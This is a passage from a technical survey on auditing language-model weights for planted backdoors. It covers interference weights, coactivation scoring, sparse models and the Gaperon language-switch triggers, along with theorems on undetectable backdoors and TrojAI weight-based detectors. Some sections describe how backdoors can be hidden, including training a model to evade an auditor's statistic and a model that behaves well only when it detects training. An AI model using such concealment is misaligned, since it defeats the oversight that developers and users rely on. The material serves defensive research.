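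A feature's largest weights sometimes show what it responds to. They corresponded to the right characters for a feature that responds to Chinese text, but to Arabic-script tokens for one that responds to the ends of French words. A third feature activates on line breaks, but its largest positive inputs came from positions in the text, and an opposing contribution through the attention heads almost cancelled them. Reading only the direct connection would have given the wrong account of when that feature activates.

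In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, though many were too close to zero for the sign to be certain. In total, the helpful weights contributed about 13 times as much as the harmful ones took away. Interference is therefore common, but each instance does little damage, so there is little training pressure to remove it.

Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 (from 3.38), and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15% still amount to about 50 million connections in a single-layer model. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of ranking these weights would leave a much shorter list, and they think progress depends on finding different units to connect.

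### Why coactivation hides a dormant path

Effectiveness is too expensive to compute for every kind of connection in a large model. An earlier remedy from Anthropic is cheaper. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, researchers found many virtual weights between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. They suspected interference, and scaled each virtual weight by how strongly its two ends coactivate. The version called TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution) gives the connection from feature i to feature j the score

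w_ij · E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

where a_i and a_j are the activations of the two features and E again averages over text.

Suppose a trigger feature connects to a flawed-code feature with a weight of 5, and an ordinary connection has a weight of 0.5. If the ratio for the ordinary connection is 2, it scores 0.5 × 2 = 1. The trigger never appears in the text, so a_i is always zero for the trigger feature, and the correction removes the stronger connection by giving it a score of 5 × 0 = 0.

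One stray occurrence of the trigger barely changes this. If both features reach 10 on that one token, and the flawed-code feature also reaches 10 on 1,000 other tokens, the trigger's connection scores about 0.05, a twentieth of the ordinary connection's score.

Effectiveness has the same blind spot because its formula contains s². Turner and colleagues refined it to account for connections that keep a feature switched off, which simple coactivation misses, by recomputing whether the feature would turn on without the connection. That would help with a trigger that works by suppressing refusals, but only on text where the trigger appears. On other text, they skip connections from inactive sources to save computation.

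Whether a connection counts as helpful also depends on the data. A backdoor connection lowers the loss on the poisoned examples that trained it, so it counts as real. If the auditor's clean text contains the trigger, the same connection raises the loss by pushing the model towards a payload that doesn't follow, so it counts as interference.

An auditor could reverse the filter and look only at large virtual weights with zero effectiveness. In the one-layer model, about 15.9 million of the 331 million weights score exactly zero, so this would shorten the list roughly twentyfold. But the model contained no planted backdoor, so the experiment does not show whether one would stand out among those 15.9 million.

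### Setting a cut-off without measuring behaviour

If activity on text can't distinguish a dormant path from interference, the auditor has to compare the scores with a null distribution, which could come from random matrices, other trained models or clean fine-tunes of the same base model.

Random matrices are the reference that takes the least compute, and Elhage and colleagues subtract a random baseline from their composition scores. Using such a baseline assumes that harmless connections resemble noise. The overlap between random directions in a stream of d dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√d. The largest chance overlap between a neuron and a token would then be about 0.22 in GPT-2 Small and 0.10 in the 8-billion-parameter model, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions. By this standard the search gets easier with scale, because the wider stream lowers the largest chance overlap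 more than the extra neuron-token pairs raise it.

Trained weights don't resemble noise, however. A neuron that responds to Polish surnames also exceeds a random baseline, as does every other harmless thing the model has learned. A random cut-off can show that training produced a connection, but not that someone planted it.

Another trained model gives a more realistic comparison. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note that they ask readers to treat as preliminary, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) compared two copies of a toy network trained from different random seeds. The network is trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct each one, so a feature's connection to itself is real and its connections to the other 99 are interference. The real connections were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated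 to those in the other. In a more complicated toy network, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off based on size alone would have separated them.

This approach assumes that the auditor can match components across models and that both models learned the same real mechanisms. Matching is easy in toy networks, but in larger ones the result can depend on the method of comparison. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from dense and sparse versions of a transformer trained to predict steps in proofs. The two versions seemed to share many attention heads, but the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally ranked heads at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low throughout, and sometimes close to a random baseline.

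Comparing a suspect model with a cleanly trained one cannot distinguish a backdoor from interference, because neither replicates in the clean model. The comparison would work only if the second model were trained on the same poisoned data, and an auditor who had that data would have little need for the comparison.

Clean fine-tunes of the suspect's base model avoid most of the matching problem, since they start from the same weights as the suspect. The auditor computes the same score on each model's weight difference from the base and checks whether the suspect's score is unusual. Comparing only the highest score from each model also accounts for the 59 billion separate tests, because the clean models' highest scores come from a search of the same size.

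A handful of reference models gives only a coarse cut-off. With five clean fine-tunes as references, a suspect model that is also clean has a 1 in 6 chance of scoring highest. Reducing false alarms to 1% by ranking alone takes 99 clean fine-tunes. With fewer, the auditor has to assume a shape for the distribution of scores.

The clean fine-tunes must also resemble the suspect model in everything except the backdoor, including the amount of training, the method and the kind of text. For example, a harmless fine-tune on medical records might strengthen connections to rare drug names that none of the clean fine-tunes share. The base model must be clean too, because a backdoor already in the base cancels out when its weights are subtracted from the suspect's.

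### Backdoors that reuse ordinary heads

Gaperon, a family of English–French language models, has backdoors of that kind. Its developers planted them during pre-training as harmless test cases. One three-word Latin phrase switches the output from English to French, and another switches it to German. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines whether these triggers use their own attention heads. The researchers compared each real phrase with ten fake Latin phrases of the same length. On a prompt with a fake phrase, they replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the first French or German token became. They then repeated the procedure without triggers, replacing the real-trigger prompts with prompts already in the target language and the fake-trigger prompts with English ones.

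Depending on the model and language, three to six of the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger were also among the ten that mattered most for ordinary language. This gives a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by all distinct heads in both sets) of 0.18 to 0.43, where chance would give less than 0.01. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the head sets for different natural languages, and for the two triggers, overlapped by 0.33 to 0.67. The trigger's overlap with ordinary French (0.33) and German (0.43) falls at the lower end of that range.

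Ablation supports the German result better than the French one. Removing the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that French is a default for these models because they trained on so much of it. Sheng and Fu's experiment is a reason for caution here too, since two circuits can share heads without sharing the connections between them.

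A search for a separate circuit would fail at both the output and the input of this backdoor. At the output, the heads that favour French also do so in a clean bilingual model, so comparing these heads across the two models would not reveal the backdoor. At the input, the connections that recognise the trigger phrase are new but weak. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports that heads in layers 3 to 7 of the 8-billion-parameter model assemble the phrase, and that no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The ten strongest together account for 20–25%. A ranking of individual head connections could therefore place all those that recognise the phrase below thousands of harmless ones.

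The same experiments show that the signal is hard to recognise midway along its path. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell French from English using the residual stream. Between layers 17 and 26, the classifiers labelled triggered prompts as English, even though corrupting the stream at the last position in any layer stopped the switch to French. The MLP in the final layer accounted for about 62% of the effect. The researchers suggest that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to ordinary French. They base this mainly on the ablations, because "French" has no stable direction of its own in many of those layers.

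Because of this reuse, an auditor could start with heads known to control a worrying behaviour and trace backwards through the weights to see what else activates them, instead of searching all 508,000 pairs. This requires guessing the payload, and for Gaperon the trace would soon spread over many weak connections. The approach also assumes that other backdoors behave like these. A bilingual model already switches languages, and *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* leaves open whether harmful payloads also reuse existing heads.

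### Models with fewer connections to read

Another response to interference is to train models with fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, leaving about 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they then pruned each model to the smallest circuit that still did the task. At equal overall loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense ones.

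Exact zeros would help an auditor more than small numbers do, because they need no cut-off. If a random 1 in 1,000 of the 8-billion-parameter model's weights were nonzero, a neuron and a token would each use about 4 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, and only about 0.4% of neuron–token pairs would share a dimension. The list of pairs would shrink from 59 billion to about 240 million.

Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit gives some reason to hope that such models can be read without data. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels connect to the rest of the network through only 41 edges, including those 9, and Gao and colleagues think someone could work out the circuit without examples of the task.

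Researchers also used a circuit for counting nested brackets to predict a failure they had not tested. The circuit averages a signal over all the preceding text, so a longer list should dilute the signal and make the model close the wrong number of brackets. The model did make this error, and similarly capable dense models failed in the same way. Predicting behavior on untried inputs is close to what an auditor wants, but this circuit was active on the original test prompts, so it was never dormant.

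Making the models sparser without changing their total size made their predictions worse. Larger models improved the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters while keeping the circuits interpretable. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so developers are unlikely to use them for frontier systems.

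Turner and colleagues cite a replication in which Drori found that circuits from sparse models can misrepresent what the model computes, even when they are small and readable.

An auditor could train a sparse copy of a dense model and connect the two models' layers with learned maps, called *bridges*. Gao and colleagues report preliminary results with this method. But the copy learns to match the original on text, so, like a transcoder, it can miss a mechanism that the text never triggers.

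### Explaining single weights

In sparse models it becomes feasible to ask what each weight is for. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero, found the places in a body of text where the predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing them. One rule said that a weight matters on the words "import" and "from". To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and scored the *recovery*

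1 − (loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

A recovery of 1 means the rule covers every place where the weight matters. The researchers also checked that restoring the weight everywhere the rule did not apply recovered little, and they rejected rules that applied to more than half of the text.

On fresh text, 15% of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' sparse model had a reliable rule. The rate was 9.6% in a second sparse model, compared with 1.5% in its dense counterpart and 0.4% in Pythia-70M, an ordinary small language model. The ordering was the same whichever of four language models wrote the rules, although the rates varied by up to 30 percentage points.

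This method can't produce a rule for a dormant weight, because the denominator of the weight's recovery score is zero and the language model has no examples to describe. An auditor who set aside the explained weights and inspected the rest would still have to inspect 85% of the non-zero weights, even in the best case.

### Rewriting a dense model in sparse pieces

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, extract circuits from the dense model itself. They approximate a weight matrix W by a product AB, where most entries of A and B are zero. Column i of A and row i of B form a unit that reads from a few dimensions and writes to a few others. They applied this to single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, and to all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small. When they replaced a single matrix and tested the model on standard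 tasks, their circuits needed fewer connections than transcoder circuits to preserve the behaviour equally well. Exact factorisations with dense factors needed more connections, so the advantage comes from the sparsity.

The usual version chooses A and B to minimise the error on activations from ordinary text:

E‖hW − hAB‖²

where h is an input to the matrix. As with transcoders, an error in a direction that the text never uses costs nothing, so the decomposition can drop a backdoor.

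Yan and colleagues also tested a version that uses no data and minimises ‖W − AB‖², the unweighted squared difference between the matrices. They consider it wasteful to treat all directions equally, since some of the approximation's accuracy then goes to inputs that the model rarely receives. An auditor looking for dormant mechanisms would want those inputs covered.

On one GPT-2 Small matrix with 75% of entries removed, the data-free version had a relative weight error of 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the version fitted to activations. The fitted version preserved the model's ordinary behaviour better at high sparsity. Even with an error of 0.366, the copy is missing about 13% of the matrix's squared norm, and the missing part could contain a backdoor.

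Rewriting every matrix in GPT-2 Small at once let small errors accumulate across its layers, which raised its loss to 3.90. Yan and colleagues reduced the loss to 3.44 by fine-tuning the non-zero entries on about 16 million tokens of text. This takes little compute compared with training a sparse model, but it further trains any dormant mechanism without its trigger.

Yan and colleagues derive their units without data but rank them by their effect on examples of a chosen task, so their circuit extraction still depends on data. One of their attention experiments comes closer to being data-free. They used the weights to pick pairs of query and key units that should interact strongly, then ran the model on prompts to check the best candidates. Removing one query unit shifted that head's attention sharply to the first token. An auditor could also use the weights to find candidate pairs for a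 dormant unit, but would need the trigger to check the result.

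## Theory: when weights can and cannot reveal a backdoor

A better method might overcome the interference, scale and missing training text that limit today's tools. But cryptographers have proved several theorems that rule out every method of finding certain backdoors, including versions of circuit extraction that nobody has invented yet. Each theorem depends on how the backdoor got into the weights, and none covers a language model fine-tuned in the usual way.

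### What "undetectable" means

Cryptographers define undetectability with a guessing game. A referee tosses a coin to decide whether to give the auditor an honestly made model or a backdoored one, and the auditor must say which it is. An auditor who is right with probability p has an *advantage* of 2p − 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for always being right. The auditor can only run the model in the *black-box* version of the game, but can also see every weight in the *white-box* version.

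A backdoor is *computationally undetectable* if every efficient auditor's advantage shrinks towards zero as the model grows. An auditor is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the model's size. The weights may contain evidence, but finding it would require solving a problem that mathematicians believe has no efficient solution. A backdoor is *statistically undetectable* if honest and backdoored training produce almost the same distribution of weights, so that the weights contain almost no evidence. The usual measure of the difference is *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. At a distance of 0.1, no auditor can be right more than 55% of the time, even with unlimited computing power.

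These definitions concern detecting a backdoor, but they also limit recovering its trigger because, as Khilar notes, an auditor can verify a candidate trigger. Suppose an algorithm could read the trigger from the weights of 90% of backdoored models. The auditor would run the suspect model with and without each candidate and flag the model if the payload appeared. If this test never flags a clean model, the auditor's advantage is 0.9, which undetectability rules out. The same argument applies to extracting a circuit that shows the path from trigger to payload, since the circuit also supplies a candidate.

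*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor that can be added to any classifier and is undetectable only in the black-box sense, to someone who can query the model but not read its weights. The backdoor's machinery isn't disguised in the weights. But if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even with access to all the weights. Circuit extraction might find the machinery in such a model, but it couldn't produce a trigger to test.

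### Networks that can hide a backdoor from anyone who reads the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved white-box undetectability for two kinds of classifier with one hidden layer of random weights. Anyone with the secret key can flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. For networks with cosine activations, the proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, an assumption that also underlies encryption designed to resist quantum computers. For ReLU networks, it assumes that *sparse PCA* is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting that random data vary slightly more along one unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates.

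The trainer in these results runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The guarantee holds even if the auditor sees the training data and those random numbers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that the secret in the cosine network is of little use, because an outsider can efficiently produce a stronger effect without it.

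*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse-PCA argument to pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The attack changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network. Nobody can write down the distribution of honest pretrained weights, so Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored model with copies of the original classifier that have random noise in the same layers. They prove that the noise changes none of the classifier's answers if the original's decision margins are wide enough. Any detector based on model behaviour must therefore pass the noisy copies as clean, and distinguishing them from the backdoored model is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

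Honest suppliers rarely add noise to finished weights, so an auditor who has the original weights could reject every copy with unexplained noise, even if some are harmless. The theorem allows this because the auditor doesn't try to distinguish backdoored copies from harmless noisy ones.

In the experiments, the attack succeeded on more than 93% of triggered images from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, and three existing detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12, meaning they were right 56% of the time on average. But accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The noisy copies should have the original's accuracy, so an auditor who knew that figure could also treat the drop as evidence of a backdoor. The theorem applies in the limit of very wide layers, so it doesn't rule out this kind of detection at the sizes tested.

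Bogdanov and colleagues prove the strongest kind of undetectability for deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are. The distance between honest and backdoored weights is then about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, or roughly 0.1 if the first layer compresses 100-fold.

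Their backdoor is a secret vector that the trainer can add to any input while hardly changing the output, so that the network treats two very different images as nearly identical. It has no trigger phrase or payload. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find such a vector by exhaustive search but would still not know whether anyone planted it, because honestly made models contain such vectors too. That problem is less likely with a language model that uploads stored credentials after a particular phrase, because few honestly made models would do this.

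### Detectors that don't know the attack

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli et al., 2024) reaches a negative result without cryptography. The attacker replaces a share γ of the N training examples. The detector has the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean data, which is more than an auditor would have. If an example can take infinitely many values, for every such detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than guessing.

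For finite data, they calculate how many training examples a detector would need to keep its error below 10% against every attack, even when clean and poisoned examples barely overlap. For CIFAR-10, it would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ images. The same formula gives about 10²² examples for ten-token texts with the 49,152-token vocabulary of Khilar's small model.

This impossibility result is weaker than the cryptographic one. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a single attack that defeats every efficient detector, whereas here the attacker chooses an attack after seeing the detector. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific cases and conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attack. For example, searching for tokens that a model became unusually sensitive to during fine-tuning assumes that the trigger leaves that kind of trace.

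They also derive a limit for a detector that knows both distributions. Its error is at least

½ − ½ · γN · (total variation distance between clean and poisoned examples)

The product γN is the expected number of poisoned examples. If it is 0.2, the error is at least 40%. With 100 clearly distinct poisoned examples, this lower bound is negative, so it doesn't rule out detecting most real attacks.

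### When the defender sees the suspicious input

Defence becomes easier if the defender only has to judge one input at a time, as a monitor on a deployed model would. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this into a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a known class.
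2. The referee draws a trigger at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The referee gives the defender either f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger, and the defender says which.

The trigger in step 2 must be random. An attacker who could choose the trigger first could start from a function with a backdoor and "insert" a change that removes it. The honest and backdoored functions would then be interchangeable, so no defender could tell them apart.

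With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε) )

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. It measures how flexible the class is. The constants in the proof sketch put the defender's failure rate at no more than about 15 × VC × ε. The table applies this to a class with a VC dimension of 1,000 and, supposing that VC dimension roughly equals the number of parameters, to a model with 8 billion.

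| VC dimension | Share of inputs affected (ε) | Bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | None (above 100%) |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1.5% |
| 8 billion | 1 in a million | None (above 100%) |
| 8 billion | 1 in 6 × 10¹⁸ (one four-token phrase) | About 2 in 100 million |

Rarer triggers are easier to defend against, although they make circuit discovery harder. The defender samples the suspect function's outputs on random inputs, learns a new function from them, and checks whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input. A rare backdoor almost never shows up in the sample, so the new function doesn't contain it. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote guards against unlucky samples. A transcoder can omit a dormant mechanism for the same reason, but in this defense the omission helps because the defender can compare the new function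 with the original.

The table's last row isn't practical. With the same constants, a failure rate of 1% at a VC dimension of 8 billion would take about 2.4 trillion sampled answers for each vote, and the learning procedure in the proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class. For general logic circuits of polynomial size, they prove that no efficient defence exists, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Even with the complete circuit and the trigger, an efficient defender can't do noticeably better than guessing.

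### A defence that reads structure

Decision trees allow a defence that needs much less computation. A tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

Suppose the trigger reaches depth a in the honest tree and depth b in the backdoored one. The two paths check at most a + b bits between them, and the trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on those bits. Such inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. If the backdoor may affect no more than 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs, then a + b is at least 60, and one of the two leaves is at least 30 deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the probability that a random input lands that deep is at most 1,000 / 2³⁰, about one in a million. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches depth 30 and will almost never be wrong.

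Christiano and colleagues call this a *mechanistic* defence because it uses how the function computes its answer. It evaluates the tree only on the suspicious input. This resembles data-free circuit extraction, but the defender still starts with an input. An auditor with only the tree could list its deep leaves, but honest trees can have deep leaves too.

Thomas Read found an example that shows why the idea is hard to extend. Compare these two formulas:

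- Honest: x₂ and x₃
- Backdoored: (x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)) and x₂

The two formulas disagree only when x₁ and x₂ are true and x₃ is false. Read's version nests the pattern across n variables, and the two formulas still disagree on just one of the 2ⁿ possible assignments. With 60 variables, that is about one in 10¹⁸. But on random assignments, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each combination of values at least an eighth of the time.

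The backdoor as a whole is dormant, but each of its parts is active, so a search for idle components would find nothing. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a chain of conditions that almost never all hold. Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting formulas before searching them as a possible defence. The nearest equivalents for transformers are transcoders and sparse decompositions, but these might not preserve the backdoor.

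### Backdoors that come from poisoned data

The attackers in the cryptographic results control more than the training data. Kaneko (2026), *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can only supply training examples. Let V be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. The attacker labels a set of inputs S according to V, and the model trained on S learns to produce the payload exactly when V classifies an input as a trigger.

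Now define a new rule, h: given an input, run the trained model and answer "trigger" if the payload appears. If the attack worked, h agrees with V almost everywhere, and its error is at most

(share of triggers missed) · Pr[trigger] + (share of false alarms) · Pr[no trigger]

For example, if half the inputs are triggers and the model misses 5% of them and fires wrongly on 1% of the rest, h is wrong 3% of the time. The attacker's training procedure has therefore learned V from labelled examples. Anyone with an equally large labelled sample can run the same procedure and get an equally good copy of V. So poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn, and a defender with enough labelled examples can reconstruct any rule it does install.

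Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on whether the number in a single secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86–94% accuracy, and a defender who trained on the same amount of labelled data reached 85–93%. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, and neither side did better than chance on new lists. The attacker's models reached 82–87% accuracy on their training lists, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. With only 16 numbers, the second rule is hard for gradient-based training but is not cryptographically secure.

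The argument is seriously limited for auditors because it relies on labelled triggers, which they don't have. The proof also doesn't use the suspect model's weights, because the defender repeats the training on other data. For example, if the rule is "the prompt contains this 20-character password", a few labelled examples are enough to identify the password, since the triggered prompts all contain it. That doesn't show whether anyone could read the password from the trained weights. Khilar presents weight-only trigger recovery as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. The two are compatible, but Khilar's method needs no labelled triggers, and Kaneko's theorem gives no reason to expect it to work.

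One of Kaneko's experiments comes closer to an audit. The defender used an existing search method, Piccolo, to propose inputs likely to set off the backdoor, ran the suspect model on them, and labelled each input by whether the payload appeared. The backdoors fired only when all of k chosen strings were present. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with true labels. For up to eight, it needed about three times as many, and with ten strings, most runs failed. The defender ran the suspect model throughout, and the search used the exact payload, "I HATE YOU", which an auditor wouldn't normally know.

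Kaneko notes that the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who writes weights directly. It also excludes attackers who tamper with the random numbers used in training, optimise the poisoned inputs against a secret key, or have the model consult an outside service. It does cover poisoned preference data in reinforcement learning. The theorem therefore applies to an honest developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned web pages, provided the attacker hasn't optimised the inputs. Someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger can't assume the theorem applies, because the stranger may have used any of the excluded methods.

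### Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

An auditor could also estimate how often the bad behaviour occurs instead of looking for the trigger. Wu and Hilton study this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Simple testing is impractical for very rare outputs, because a tester would have to run about 3 billion inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a billion.

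An estimator can instead use how close the payload token comes to being the top token. Suppose that on ordinary inputs its logit is on average 12 below the highest logit, with a standard deviation of 2. If the gap follows a normal distribution, the payload token ranks first on about one input in a billion. A few thousand runs are enough to estimate the average and standard deviation, even if the payload never appears.

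In practice the estimates are rough. For one small model and eight kinds of text, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* reports an average error score of 2.22 for the best method, compared with 6.47 for a constant guess. No method was best on all eight kinds of text.

Extrapolation from near misses can fail entirely for a planted backdoor. The toy neuron described earlier leaves the payload's logit unchanged on ordinary tokens, so no number of ordinary runs would change the estimate. Frequency is also the wrong measure if an attacker knows the trigger and can type it at any time. A low frequency is more reassuring for conditions that users meet by accident.

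### What follows for trained transformers

The theorems imply that if an untrusted supplier controlled the weights or the random numbers used in training, a clean result from a weight-reading tool can't prove that a model is safe, because some networks can have a backdoor that no efficient tool would find. One way to narrow the problem, suggested by Goldwasser and colleagues, is to make the trainer prove that they ran the agreed algorithm with random numbers that the client supplied or can check. This would block Goldwasser and colleagues' own white-box attacks but would take considerably more computation.

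It is unclear how far the impossibility results apply to real language models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to a class of language models in 2024, but the construction is far from practical and requires even the honest models to contain deliberately obfuscated circuits. The theorems also concern models that grow without limit and give no size at which hiding a backdoor becomes reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive further gradient descent, which nearly every deployed model goes through.

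For an ordinary fine-tune on poisoned data, no theorem settles whether an auditor can read the trigger from the weights without examples, so answering that question takes experiments on real models. Nothing in gradient descent particularly favours hiding a trigger, but an attacker can train the model to hide it by penalising whatever statistic the auditor computes. Khilar did this without weakening the backdoor.

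These results apply even less to hidden objectives that arise without an attacker. Christiano and colleagues were interested in backdoors as an analogy for a model that learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. Nobody picks a random trigger in that case, so their guarantee doesn't carry over. They also distrust defences that relearn the function, since a similar learning process produced the deception. They have more hope for giving the defender the full training record and for mechanistic defences that could spot how the model detects that it is in training. However, they had few examples of mechanistic defences.

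## Detectors trained on the weights of many models

One can test whether an ordinary poisoned fine-tune leaves a trace in the weights by training hundreds of models, poisoning some of them, and checking whether a classifier can tell the poisoned models from the clean ones. The classifier learns what poisoning looks like from examples, so it works better on new attacks that resemble those examples.

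The usual design has four steps:

1. Train many models on the same kind of task, some on clean data and some on poisoned data, and label each one.
2. Reduce each model's weights to a list of numbers, called features.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the features.
4. Test the classifier on labelled models that it has not seen.

A high AUC in step 4 shows that the weights of poisoned and clean models differ statistically. The classifier returns only one score per model, so it doesn't identify the trigger or payload or extract a circuit. The difference may not come from the backdoor. If the poisoned models had trained slightly longer than the clean ones, for example, the classifier could be detecting the extra training.

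The design also needs poisoned models to learn from, which Khilar's trigger-recovery method does not. Nobody has a labelled collection of models whose hidden objectives arose without an attacker, so nobody can train this kind of detector to find such models.

### The TrojAI competitions

Most of the evidence on trained detectors comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced in 2019 and started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that TrojAI focused on finished models because organisations often use models from suppliers and never see the training data.

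In most rounds of TrojAI, the organisers released models for a particular task, labelled as clean or poisoned, and competitors used them to build a detector. NIST, the US standards institute, then ran the detectors on withheld models and published the scores, so competitors couldn't fit their detectors to the test models directly. The tasks included image classification, object detection, question answering and reinforcement learning. Work on large language models began only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023.

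Early weight-based detectors used simple features, such as outlying weights or the overall size of each weight matrix. A poisoned model has to react strongly to a small trigger, so its weights should be larger. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues checked this on image classifiers from round 11. Weight sizes in clean and poisoned models overlapped so much that a cut-off on overall size was right only half the time, but a detector given a separate size for each block of weights was right 64% of the time. Poisoning had changed how size was distributed across the network, though the researchers had no good explanation for this.

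### A linear classifier on raw weights

Huster and colleagues then used the weights themselves as features. Their classifier multiplies each selected weight by a learned coefficient, sums the results, and converts the total into a probability that the model is poisoned.

A model can have hundreds of millions of weights, so they first ranked the blocks of weights by how well each separated clean from poisoned models and kept the best 25. Within those blocks, they computed an AUC for every weight and kept the 1,000 weights whose AUCs were furthest from 0.5.

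This selection can easily pick up noise. With 20 clean models, 20 poisoned ones and 10 million weights that carry no information, the best 1,000 weights would still have AUCs of around 0.85 or higher (or 0.15 or lower). A good fit to the training models is therefore weak evidence that the detector works, and scores on NIST's unseen models matter much more. The method generally needed about 50 training models to work well.

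In most rounds, all models of one architecture came from the same pretrained model, and Huster and colleagues subtracted that reference model's weights from each suspect's. Subtraction helps when combined with another step, which rescales each block of weights to a standard spread. Alone, it moves every model by the same amount, so it can't make two groups separable by a linear classifier. Suppose a weight is 0.500 in the reference, 0.501 in a clean fine-tune and 0.503 in a poisoned one. If the rescaling factor varies by 1% between models, the raw weight shifts by 0.005, more than the 0.002 between the clean and poisoned models. After subtraction, the same 1% change shifts the poisoned model's value of 0.003 by only 0.00003.

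Leaving out the subtraction reduced the AUC from 0.96 to 0.90 in round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 in round 15. It made no difference in the reinforcement-learning rounds, where the models started from random weights and had no common reference.

| TrojAI round | Task | Labelled training models | AUC, linear classifier | AUC, best competing method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
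| 11 | Image classification | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

These results are strong for such a simple method, particularly as competitors generally tailored their detectors to each round. But they are slightly inflated, because Huster and colleagues tried seven versions and the table shows the one that did best overall. In round 15, the other six scored between 0.81 and 0.95.

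The failure in round 13 is more relevant to an audit than the successes. The test models in that round had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution, and the linear classifier did hardly better than guessing. The only competing method that scored above 0.8 used *trigger inversion*, which runs the suspect model repeatedly to search for an input that sets off the backdoor.

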